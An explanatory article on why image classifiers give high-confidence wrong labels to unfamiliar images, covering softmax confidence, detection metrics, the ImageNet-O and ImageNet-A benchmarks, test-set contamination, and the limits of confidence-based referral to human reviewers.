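# Confident, consistent errors of image classifiers on unfamiliar images, and what they mean for oversight

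## Why a classifier can be sure about something it never learned

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a list. Its builders fix the list before training and usually include no entry for "none of these", so a photograph of something that isn't on the list still gets a label. Often the network gives that label a low probability, so anyone reading the output can tell that it may be wrong. But for some ordinary, unaltered photographs the probability is high, and for some of those it is high in many networks that different teams trained separately. These errors matter for oversight because common ways of supervising an automated system rely on it being less sure when it is wrong, or on a second system disagreeing with it.

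### A thousand classes

Most of the networks in this research learned from ImageNet-1K, a set of labelled photographs first assembled for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers made it. They took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and had people check that each photograph showed the object in question. The 2012 version holds 1,431,167 images, each with one official label. The organisers keep the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, so researchers usually measure accuracy on the 50,000 separate validation images.

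ImageNet's thousand classes are a lopsided selection. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that dog breeds make up more than 10% of the classes, and that "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are classes while "black cat" is not. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three classes are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. There is no class for nurses or plumbers. Training rewards a network for telling the thousand classes apart and never includes a picture for which declining to answer would be right.

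### From scores to confidence

For each picture, the network computes 1,000 numbers, one per class, called scores or logits. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 100%. The largest one is the network's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

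Suppose a picture gets a score of 10 for one class, 5 for another and 0 for the remaining 998. The exponentials of these scores are about 22,026, 148 and 1. Summed over all 1,000 classes, they come to about 23,173, so the top class gets a confidence of 95% and the runner-up 0.6%. Exponentials grow fast, so modest changes in the scores can change the confidence a lot. Raising the top score to 12 would increase its confidence to 99.3%, and lowering it to 7 would reduce it to 49%.

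If we subtract 6 from every score, so that the top class has 4, the runner-up −1 and all the rest −6, the confidence is still 95%. Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If we read a score as the amount of evidence for a class (a loose but natural reading), the second picture contains much less evidence for every class, yet the confidence is the same. Softmax keeps the preference among the known classes but discards how familiar the picture is overall.

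*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between two questions. Confidence measures how clearly one known label outscores the others, but the reader wants to know whether the picture belongs to any known class at all. In the paper's example, a network that separates cats from dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it as one of them, although it resembles neither.

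Low confidence isn't a reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar either. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet-1K classes, and the probability then spreads over several right answers. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues found that networks were markedly less certain on such images than on other validation images, and that measures of uncertainty barely distinguished these multi-class images from pictures of unknown things.

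One obvious fix is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network on keyboards, porcupines, and an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The class only covers things that resemble its examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything.

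### New things, and known things in a new style

An image is *in-distribution* if it shows an object from one of the classes the network learned, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it shows none. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, apply this strictly and exclude a picture from OOD if it has even one known object in the background. They count a photograph of a northern elephant seal as OOD for ImageNet-1K because the nearest class is "sea lion" and an elephant seal isn't a sea lion.

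Some authors use the term more broadly to include known classes in an unfamiliar style, such as a cartoon or a blurred photograph of a dog. A new class is called *semantic shift* and a new style is called *covariate shift*. The network should still label a blurry dog as a dog, but it should decline to label the elephant seal, because none of its labels is right.

Detectors meant to flag new classes can also react to changes in how a known class is shown, such as zoom. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which is a known class. The network still labelled it an ostrich, with its confidence down from about 100% to 98%. But ViM, a newer detector that also uses the network's internal features, rated the original as more ordinary than 99% of their new-class pictures and the zoomed version as more ordinary than only 61.6% of them.

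Researchers also sort OOD images into *near* and *far* by how close they are in meaning to the classes a network was trained on. For a network trained on ten everyday classes, such as birds and trucks, images of apples and bottles are near and handwritten digits are far. Sorting by meaning is harder with a thousand varied classes, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standardised set of tests, instead grouped the ImageNet-1K test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. For those test sets, the claim that near-OOD images are harder to detect is therefore partly true by definition. Studies also differ on which images count as near. *OpenOOD v1.5* classifies the OpenImage-O collection as far, while *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) classifies it as near.

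### Confidence as a detector, and how to score one

The simplest OOD detector flags every picture on which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a benchmark for later methods. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They concluded that confidence values are misleading on their own but useful for ranking pictures, since wrong and OOD cases tend to get lower confidence than correct ones.

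A standard measure of this ordering is the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly drawn OOD image as more suspicious than a randomly drawn ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network trained on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report that confidence reaches an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD images and 85% on far-OOD ones.

Newer detectors have improved little on softmax confidence for the harder cases. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so a natural alternative is the raw top score. When Yang and colleagues tested it on 13 networks with a hand-cleaned set of new-class images, AUROC rose from 79.8% to 80.5%. The best of the nine methods they compared reached 80.7%. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still treat confidence as the standard baseline for the related task of telling a network's correct answers from its errors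 on distorted or restyled images of known classes. Their method adds a check on whether the network's internal features look typical of the class it chose, and gains between 0.1 and 0.9 points of AUROC on the three networks they highlight. They say the method can't catch an input whose features are typical of the wrong class.

Two other measures are common. The first is the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits tests where OOD images are a minority. A common way to calculate it is to rank the images from lowest to highest confidence, find the precision at each OOD image (the share of images up to and including that one that are OOD), and average those precisions. Suppose there are ten ordinary images and two OOD ones. If the OOD images rank first and second, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/2, and the AUPR is 100%. If they rank third and sixth, both precisions are 1/3,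 and the AUPR is 33%. If they rank last, because the network was more confident on them than on all the ordinary images, the precisions are 1/11 and 2/12, and the AUPR is 13%.

In a large test, a random order gives an AUPR close to the proportion of OOD images, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that proportion. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives a chance level of about 16.67% for ImageNet-O, a benchmark of images selected to fool one network. A detector with an AUPR of 17% on ImageNet-O is therefore useless. On a large test with equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution images, a useless detector would get about 50%, and even an exactly reversed order would get about 31%.

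The second measure, FPR@95, fixes the threshold first. Set it so that 95% of ordinary images pass, and count what share of the OOD images pass as well. If 60 out of 100 do, the FPR@95 is 60%. Li and colleagues found an average above 60% across 14 networks for methods that use only the scores or the probabilities, confidence among them. The thresholds involved can be low: for the two networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate, a confidence of 38% was already enough to pass. (Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, which swaps the roles of the two groups, so figures under this name are not always comparable.)

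### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The simplest oversight rule uses the same threshold. The system acts on the label if the confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise a person looks at the picture. The idea of letting a classifier abstain predates deep networks; *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) traces the theory of the tradeoff between errors and rejections back to Chow.

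Referring uncertain images to an expert can work well. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, trained a network to identify 759 kinds of diatom, a microscopic alga that biologists use to monitor fresh water. Few specialists can identify diatoms, so the aim was to save their time. With a threshold of 93.4%, the system classified 66.2% of the test images itself and sent the rest to an expert. Its macro-F1, a score that weights every species equally, was 99% on the images it kept, compared with 90% on the full test set.

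That success depended on nearly all the diatom network's mistakes being among its less confident answers. The test used diatoms from the same atlases as the training images. The picture in the worked example above had a confidence of 95%, so it would have cleared the 93.4% threshold without anyone seeing it, whether it showed the top class or something the network was never trained on. Raising the threshold to 96% would catch it, but it would also send the expert every correct answer between 93.4% and 96%. An error at 99.9% would still pass. The expert reviews only what the rule selects, so their skill makes no difference to a confident error. Hendrycks and Gimpel described this danger in medicine, where a diagnostic model could be confident on exactly the cases it should flag for a human.

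### Three claims about shared errors

A single network's confident error is a problem for the referral rule. Whether a second network would help depends on what the two have in common, and people often confuse three claims about this. *Shared failure* means that both networks are wrong on the same image, *shared confidence* means that both are highly confident on it, and *same-label error* means that both give it the same wrong class. The table shows invented outputs for one photograph of an elephant seal.

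| Network A | Network B | Shared failure | Shared confidence | Same-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea lion, 97% | sea lion, 95% | yes | yes | yes |
| sea lion, 97% | hippopotamus, 96% | yes | yes | no |
| sea lion, 30% | sea lion, 25% | yes | no | yes |

Only the pattern in the first row would get past both the label comparison and the referral rule. In the second row, the labels differ, so comparing them would reveal a problem even though both confidences look fine. In the third row, the labels agree, but the referral rule would send the picture to a person.

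For a true out-of-distribution (OOD) image, the entry in the first column is always "yes". No class on the list is right, so any two networks that have to choose one will both be wrong, and reporting their shared failure adds no information. It is more useful to report whether both are *confident*. Shared failure is a real finding on images of known classes, where a right answer exists.

Average scores can't show whether two networks make the same errors either. Suppose each network has an FPR@95 of 60% on the same 100 OOD images. The number of images that both accept could be anywhere from 20 to 60, and would be about 36 if the errors were independent. Finding the actual number requires comparing the networks image by image. Their labels also need to be compared, because two networks can be confident about all the same images and still label them differently.

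Errors are consistent if different models make the same ones, and predictable if someone can say in advance what they will be. Five screens that display the same random number are consistent, but nobody can predict the number. Conversely, an engineer might know that one network tends to label seals as sea lions and another tends to label them as hippopotamuses, so their errors are predictable but not consistent. If networks match closely, running one on a picture gives a forecast of what the others will output, but this only works for pictures someone already has.

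## The ImageNet-O benchmark and the networks tested on it

Hendrycks and colleagues built the ImageNet-O benchmark from photographs of things outside the ImageNet-1K classes. They kept the photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, then tested other networks on them. Much of the case that confident errors carry over from one network to another depends on this benchmark, so it matters how they picked the images and scored the networks.

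### Letting one network choose the pictures

The technique, *adversarial filtration*, is to run a chosen model on a large pool of unaltered images and keep only those the model gets wrong. To make the better-known "adversarial examples", an attacker instead takes a picture that a network labels correctly and changes its pixels slightly until the network mislabels it. Most pictures altered in this way fool only networks of the same family as the one the attacker used.

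Language researchers had used filtration before, mainly to remove the easiest questions from a dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed images of intermediate difficulty, keeping only the hardest. They had no strong reason to expect that these images would also fool other networks. In the language work, GPT-1 did not reliably fail on questions that the model BERT got wrong, even though GPT-1 was the weaker model.

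Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, a collection of about 14 million photographs that includes ImageNet-1K. (Essentially the same collection is also called ImageNet-21K.) They removed every image that belonged to an ImageNet-1K class, ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, and kept the images on which its confidence was high, though they did not specify a cut-off. Graduate students then selected the visually clear images by hand. They had memorised the ImageNet-1K classes beforehand because many photographs show several objects, any of which might belong to one of those classes. Building this set and a companion set took several months. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that some of the selected images still contained objects from ImageNet-1K classes.

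The benchmark has 2,000 images. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them with 200 of the 1,000 known classes in ImageNet-1K. These classes cover most of the dataset's broad categories and include goldfish, triceratops, jellyfish and armadillo.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a picture of a photosphere, the visible surface of a star, which the ResNet-50 labelled "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. It labelled verdigris, the green crust that forms on copper, "jigsaw puzzle", also with 99% confidence. A person would immediately see that both labels are wrong. Other images are closer to a known class. For example, ImageNet-1K has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex.

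Earlier tests used close-up textures, scenes from a place-recognition dataset, or computer-generated blobs. Such images differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways at once, and a detector can sometimes flag them from local pixel statistics, regardless of what they show. ImageNet-O instead takes its images from ImageNet-22K, which the ImageNet organisers collected in the same way as the 1K photographs, so the main difference is the class. Zhang and colleagues later followed the same principle in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the known classes.

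### ImageNet-A, the companion set

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs of objects from 200 known classes, so each photograph has a correct label. Networks mislabel most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes for which a mistake would be egregious. They argue that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a network's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier.

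The researchers downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded an image if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Some mix-ups, such as Persian cat and lynx, were heavily overrepresented among the remaining images, so they kept at most 15 images of each. Students chose the final images by hand. For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mix-ups left 1,452, and the students selected 80. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

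After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several patterns in the mistakes:

- Networks rely heavily on colour and texture. One gave the label "banana" to a picture with high confidence, and recolouring the picture was enough to make the label correct.
- They pick up on backgrounds. Hummingbird feeders lead to "hummingbird", snow to "shovel", and leafy branches to "capuchin monkey".
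- They stretch a shape too far. Thin radiating lines become a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), and digital clocks become keyboards or calculators.
- Their labels can be unstable. Successive frames of a swimming alligator got erratic and unrelated labels, and in other pictures of it the labels were "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Apart from the recoloured banana, these patterns are mostly impressions from browsing images, supported by heatmaps of the areas that influenced the label. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that some of the patterns may also explain the errors on ImageNet-O. This seems plausible, since a glowing photosphere could share colour and texture with a jellyfish, and cracked verdigris could have lines like those of a jigsaw puzzle, but nobody edited those two pictures to check.

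Networks have since improved a lot on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network of the late 2010s, labelled about 2% of it correctly. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.8% for a network with 40 million adjustable parameters and 40.1% for an existing design with 100 million. Confidence is still a poor guide to whether an answer on these images is right. Shin and Kim tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches). The AUROC was 68% on ImageNet-A and 83% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions that were not filtered to be this hard.

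### Where the chance level comes from

The chance level of 16.67% follows from the make-up of the test. The ordinary images are the ImageNet validation photographs of the 200 known classes. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, which makes 10,000. With the 2,000 unfamiliar images, the test has 12,000 in total, and the unfamiliar share is

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 1/6 ≈ 16.67%.

A random ranking gives an AUPR close to that share. The lowest possible AUPR is about 8.8%, which a network would get if it were more confident on every unfamiliar image than on every ordinary one. On a scale from 8.8% to 100%, a network at 16% is barely worse than guessing.

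Because the unfamiliar images are a minority, the AUPR scale is also quite compressed near the bottom. If the confidence values of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUPR of 25% would correspond to an AUROC of about 63%, and an AUPR of about 48% to an AUROC of 80%. Real confidence values don't follow bell curves, so these conversions are rough, but they help when comparing ImageNet-O with benchmarks that report AUROC.

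### Networks that played no part in the selection

*Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, lists scores for 27 networks. Here are the scores for nine of them, with softmax confidence as the detector.

| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
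| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in the table from scratch, separately from the networks used to filter the images, so its score also tests whether the images fool a network that was not used to select them. It scores at chance level, as do AlexNet and DenseNet-121, whose designs are quite different. Ten of the 27 networks score below 16.67%.

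The DeiT networks are vision transformers and use no convolutions, the small sliding filters that the older networks depend on. They do better, but DeiT-base's score of 24.8% is still only about one and a half times the chance level. Results on ImageNet-A improved much more across the same range of networks, from about 2% to 28%.

The collection built by Yang and colleagues makes it unlikely that these scores are low simply because ImageNet-22K photographs are hard to tell from ImageNet-1K ones. Yang and colleagues also took their images from ImageNet-21K, but they selected them class by class and did not choose images for their ability to fool a network. They excluded organisms and any class that contains a known class or falls within one, which left 5,074 candidate classes, and they compared 13,831 pairs of neighbouring classes to remove ambiguous ones. Confidence reached an AUROC of about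 80% on that set, which would correspond to an AUPR of nearly 50% in a test with ImageNet-O's proportions.

The filter therefore accounts for the difference, and it used only ResNet-50s. If high confidence on an unfamiliar image were an accident of one network's training, a network not used in the filtering would find the filtered images no harder than unfiltered ones and should score near 50%. The other networks score 15% to 25%, which means that much of what made the ResNet-50 confident also makes them confident. This comparison is the best argument for transfer, but it is indirect because the two sets differ in their classes as well as in the filter. A cleaner control would run the same networks on a random sample from the pool that Hendrycks and colleagues filtered.

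*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the benchmark's creators, explains what the group meant by "transfer". Images transfer if an unseen network does not, on average, perform significantly better on them than the network used to filter them. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 clearly meet that standard. It is harder to say whether DeiT-base does, and doubtful that later networks do.

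In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers on ImageNet-O. The ResNet-50 came last, and many of the others did quite well. In the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and several others rank below ResNet-50. The two groups used different measures, but the most likely explanation is that the public ResNet-50 was the network used to filter the images, or a close relative of it, while the one in the table was new. If so, part of the confidence on these images is specific to one network, and the rest is shared with other networks.

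A score near chance means that a network's confidence doesn't separate unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, but that confidence need not be high. AUPR depends only on the order of the images, so it compares a network's confidence on unfamiliar images with its own confidence on ordinary ones. AlexNet makes many mistakes on ordinary photographs and is often unsure about them, so it could score 15% without giving the photosphere anything like 99%. We know that confidence was high on every unfamiliar image only for the ResNet-50 used for the filtering.

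Like any average score, AUPR also does not show whether two networks are confident on the same images, and it ignores the labels they assign. ImageNet-O is therefore evidence that confidence carries over between networks for the set as a whole, but it does not measure how often they give an image the same wrong label. ImageNet-A can't measure this either, because its creators capped the most common mix-ups and so removed many of the cases in which networks might repeat the same error.

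### Attempts to raise the scores

If shared training data causes the shared errors, different data might reduce them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, before training it on ImageNet-1K. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on scenes develop different internal features, with more units that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures. The AUPR was 14.9%, slightly lower than without the scenes. However, the later training on ImageNet-1K may have erased much of the difference in features, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that never train on ImageNet-1K.

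Changing the detector didn't help either:

- *The raw top score (MaxLogit).* For DenseNet-121 the AUPR went from 16.1% to 15.8%, and for the largest ResNeXt from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten networks it was slightly worse than softmax confidence.
- *A confidence branch.* This is an extra output that the network learns to use as an estimate of its own reliability. It scored 14.3%.
- *Rotation prediction.* The network also learns to work out how far someone has rotated a picture, which had helped to detect unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones. The AUPR stayed at 16.2%.

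The MaxLogit result is the most informative of the three. If the networks were confident on ImageNet-O images despite little evidence for any class, their raw top scores would be low, and MaxLogit would detect the images. It doesn't, so the top scores must be about as high as on ordinary photographs. The result is stronger evidence because the images were filtered by softmax confidence, which should have put softmax at a disadvantage against any other detector. Basart recommends MaxLogit as a stronger baseline for classifiers with many classes, but its advantage disappears on images selected in this way.

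Hendrycks and colleagues left out two other methods. ODIN adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the input, but it needs tuning on OOD images, a practice many researchers criticise. Outlier Exposure trains the network on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, but its inventors couldn't get it to work on ImageNet-1K at normal resolution.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images to make a network less dependent on incidental features, "hardly" helped on ImageNet-O. The researchers report figures for ImageNet-A, where the best variant, which pastes patches of one training image into another, raised accuracy from 2.2% to 7.3%. They also trained a network on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, and accuracy stayed below 2%. If a single flaw caused the errors, training on those 6,000 examples would probably have corrected it.

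Network size and design made more difference. Increasing a ResNet's depth from 50 to 152 layers raised its ImageNet-O score from 16.2% to 18.0%. Replacing the 152-layer version's building blocks with those of Res2Net, which process features at several scales, raised the score to 23.9%.

### Why pretraining on ImageNet-21K spoils the test

One change to the training data seemed to work. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K, its AUPR rose from 16.2% to 21.9%. They discount the gain because the ImageNet-O images also come from ImageNet-21K.

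A network that trains on ImageNet-21K has "photosphere" among its classes, and may well train on the exact photosphere photograph described earlier. This training pushes it to separate photospheres from jellyfish. When it later trains on ImageNet-1K, "photosphere" is no longer a possible answer, but the internal features that separate the two can remain. The network may then be less confident in "jellyfish" because it once learned what a photosphere looks like. That lower confidence is useful, but the benchmark is meant to measure whether a network is less sure about things that were never in its training data.

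For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues advise using only ImageNet-1K data for training and warn that the test otherwise becomes "trivial". However, their own result of 21.9% shows that the test was still hard. Confidence alone may make poor use of what a network learns in pretraining, since it depends only on the scores for the known classes. Detectors that use internal features could benefit more from pretraining.

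The overlap makes recent results hard to interpret. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks. With the best detector for each measure, the large vision transformer EVA02-L-448 reached an AUROC of 95.8% on ImageNet-O and an FPR@95 of 18.0%. That is much better than the networks of 2021, though nearly one unfamiliar image in five still passes as ordinary. But EVA02's developers pretrained it on collections that include ImageNet-21K, so ImageNet-O isn't a fair test of how it handles unfamiliar images. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the best detectors were picked after the results were in.

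The same paper introduces a benchmark made from pictures in ImageNet-1K's validation set. The lowest FPR@95 on it for any combination of network and detector was 64.4%, and every network did worse on it than on any other dataset in the comparison. Five years on, ImageNet-O is no longer especially hard for the best combinations.

Other recent papers report ImageNet-O results that can't be compared with the original scores. *CAMEx* (2025), on merging specialised parts of a network, keeps the AUPR as its measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) gives averages over six test sets, one of which is ImageNet-O. *SuperCLIP* (2025), on models that learn from pictures and captions, includes ImageNet-O among 38 datasets for "zero-shot classification accuracy" and reports 28.1% for one model. That figure can't be compared with an AUPR of 28%, because accuracy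 requires a right answer and ImageNet-O images have none among the known classes.

Measuring progress cleanly would require testing current network designs trained only on ImageNet-1K, with softmax confidence as the detector. Among the 27 networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, DeiT-base has the best result of this kind, at 24.8%.

### How common such images are

Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many ImageNet-22K photographs they had to search to find their 2,000. Without that number, we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often a network in use would meet an image like the photosphere. Adversarial filtration would produce a hard test set even if only one photograph in ten thousand fooled the network, as long as the pool was large enough.

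For ImageNet-A, we know that about 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs got through the filter. That figure may overstate the error rate on good dragonfly pictures, because people on the internet mislabel images and some of the insects may be too small or blurred to recognise. But the filter also removed many pictures that a network would get wrong in normal use, because it dropped an image if even one of ten crops got the right label.

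Results on unfiltered images better reflect the ordinary case. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports AUROCs of 67% to 87% for the softmax confidence of a ResNet-18 on five collections of unfamiliar images that nobody selected to fool a particular network. On ImageNet-O, the ResNet-18 of Hendrycks and colleagues scored below chance. Confidence is therefore of some use on unfamiliar images in general, and the ImageNet-O results represent the worst end of the range.

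That is only moderately reassuring, because the FPR@95 in the same test was between 58% and 89%. However, many of the unfamiliar images that passed will have done so with modest confidence, so a system that acts on its own only when its confidence is at least 95% would let far fewer through.

### A separate benchmark for every network

Galil and colleagues consider ImageNet-O strongly biased because it defines "hard" as "hard for a ResNet-50 with softmax confidence". It also has only one level of difficulty, which may not suit every use. Errors on the hardest images are tolerable in an entertainment app but not in a medical system.

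They therefore built a separate benchmark for each of their 525 networks. They started from ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes, along with any class that contains or falls within one of them. For instance, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is an ImageNet-1K class. They also removed classes that usually appear with an ImageNet-1K object, such as pool tables, which tend to have pool balls on them. Each remaining class needed at least 200 images.

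For each network, the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take 150 images of an unfamiliar class and average the network's confidence on them. This average is the class's *severity*.
2. Sort all the unfamiliar classes by severity.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, and pick 11 positions from the easiest group (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. Test the network on 50 other images from each class in the chosen groups.

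Using separate images in the last step matters because a few unlucky pictures alone could make a class look hard if the researchers measured severity and detection on the same images.

At level 10, detection was close to chance for all the networks. Even ViT-L/32-384, a vision transformer that beat the others at every level, had a large group of classes on which its confidence was nearly useless. A network that does well on ImageNet-O may therefore have equally bad blind spots of its own, which a test built around ResNet-50 would miss.

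Galil and colleagues found that most unfamiliar classes appear at every level of difficulty for at least one network, and they conclude that hardness is usually "subjective" and varies greatly between networks. This seems to contradict the transfer results, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. They tested 525 networks, and a class needs only one network per level to meet the criterion, so it could be hard for 500 of them and easy for a handful. Measuring how much the hard classes overlap would require comparing the severity lists of pairs of networks. The finding also concerns whole classes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues selected single photographs. The classes that are hard on average might differ between networks even if the same odd photographs are hard for them.

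More accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar classes better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average detection performance. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, also helped. So did pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but the unfamiliar classes here also come from ImageNet-21K, so the objection to testing such networks on ImageNet-O applies here too. This objection also casts some doubt on the lead of the vision transformers, since several of the successful training recipes include that pretraining.

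Galil and colleagues say that a few levels are usually enough to pick the best network, because the rankings at different levels are similar. Their own figures support this in the middle of the range, where the rank correlation between levels 4 and 5 is 0.99, but not at the top, where the correlation between levels 0 and 10 is 0.38. Success on easy unfamiliar images is therefore a rather poor predictor of which network does best on the images that matter most here.

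For example, the best version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, beat 96% of the other networks on average but fell below the median at level 10. CLIP chooses a class by comparing the picture with the class names, and Galil and colleagues suspect that similar names lead to errors. It may label many butterflies "monarch butterfly" just because they are butterflies. If so, CLIP's different training replaced some blind spots with others.

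Some classes were at the hardest level for most or even all of the networks. The viceroy, an American butterfly, looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class, except that the viceroy has a black line across its hindwing. All 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroy images "monarch", so any two of them must have given at least one image the same wrong label. If each had done this for 80% of the images, any two would have agreed on at least 60%. The networks' shared errors on this class therefore include the label as well as the confidence.

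It is debatable how much this mistake should count against the networks. Many people would make it too, and Galil and colleagues let users of their software leave such classes out. Basart similarly argues that some unfamiliar things will always resemble known ones, so it is unrealistic to expect a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes whenever a picture is unfamiliar. That argument does not excuse labelling the photosphere a jellyfish. The distinction matters for oversight because a person reviewing the images can see at a glance that the jellyfish label is wrong, but would need to know about the line on the hindwing to see that the viceroy is mislabelled.

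## Checking the test images by hand

A confident answer on an ImageNet-O photograph is an error only if the photograph shows nothing from the 1,000 known classes. The students who picked the images had tried to make sure of that. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked again by drawing 400 random images from ImageNet-O and from each of ten other collections that researchers use as unfamiliar test images, and searching every image for known objects. The table shows the results for seven of the collections.

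| Collection | Contents | Images with a known-class object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | living things | 57.0% |
| Galil and colleagues' pool | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| Textures | patterned surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-22K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

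In Places and Species, most of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures were familiar.

The ImageNet-O figure comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear pictures out of the count. The cleaned sample they released has 309 images, which implies about 78 contaminated pictures and 13 unclear ones. The standard error of a share p among n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.202 × 0.798 / 387), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 16% to 24%, or 320 to 480 of the benchmark's 2,000 images. Counting all 13 unclear pictures as contaminated would raise the estimate only to about 23%.

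### How known objects get in

Known objects get into these collections in two ways. One is *categorical contamination*, in which a whole class of the source collection is the same as a known class or a subset of one. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has "hay". ImageNet-O has pictures from the classes "pickle" and "analytical balance", which overlap with the known classes "cucumber" and "scale" respectively. Yang and colleagues also found "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O, although "dough" is a known class.

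*Incidental contamination* occurs when a picture from an unfamiliar class also contains a known object. For example, a photograph of the sky has an aeroplane in it, a table knife lies next to a plate, or the "striped" surface in a texture collection is a zebra.

Comparing class names can catch some of the first kind, but WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet, has gaps. WordNet doesn't place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, so an automatic filter lets it through. Most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds. Name filters can't catch the second kind. Software that could reliably detect known objects that stray into a picture would already have solved much of the problem the test is meant to pose, so Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that somebody has to look at every picture.

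ImageNet-O has the lowest contamination of the examined test sets that come from ImageNet-21K, probably because the students removed many bad images. The ResNet-50 filter would have increased contamination, because a network is likely to be confident that a pickle is a cucumber, and a filter that keeps high-confidence images therefore tends to keep pickles.

Test sets can also leak through the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders labeled a trained class "OOD" but left its images in that data. The detector then learns to treat the class as typical, so its scores are reversed.

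### Losing marks for a right answer

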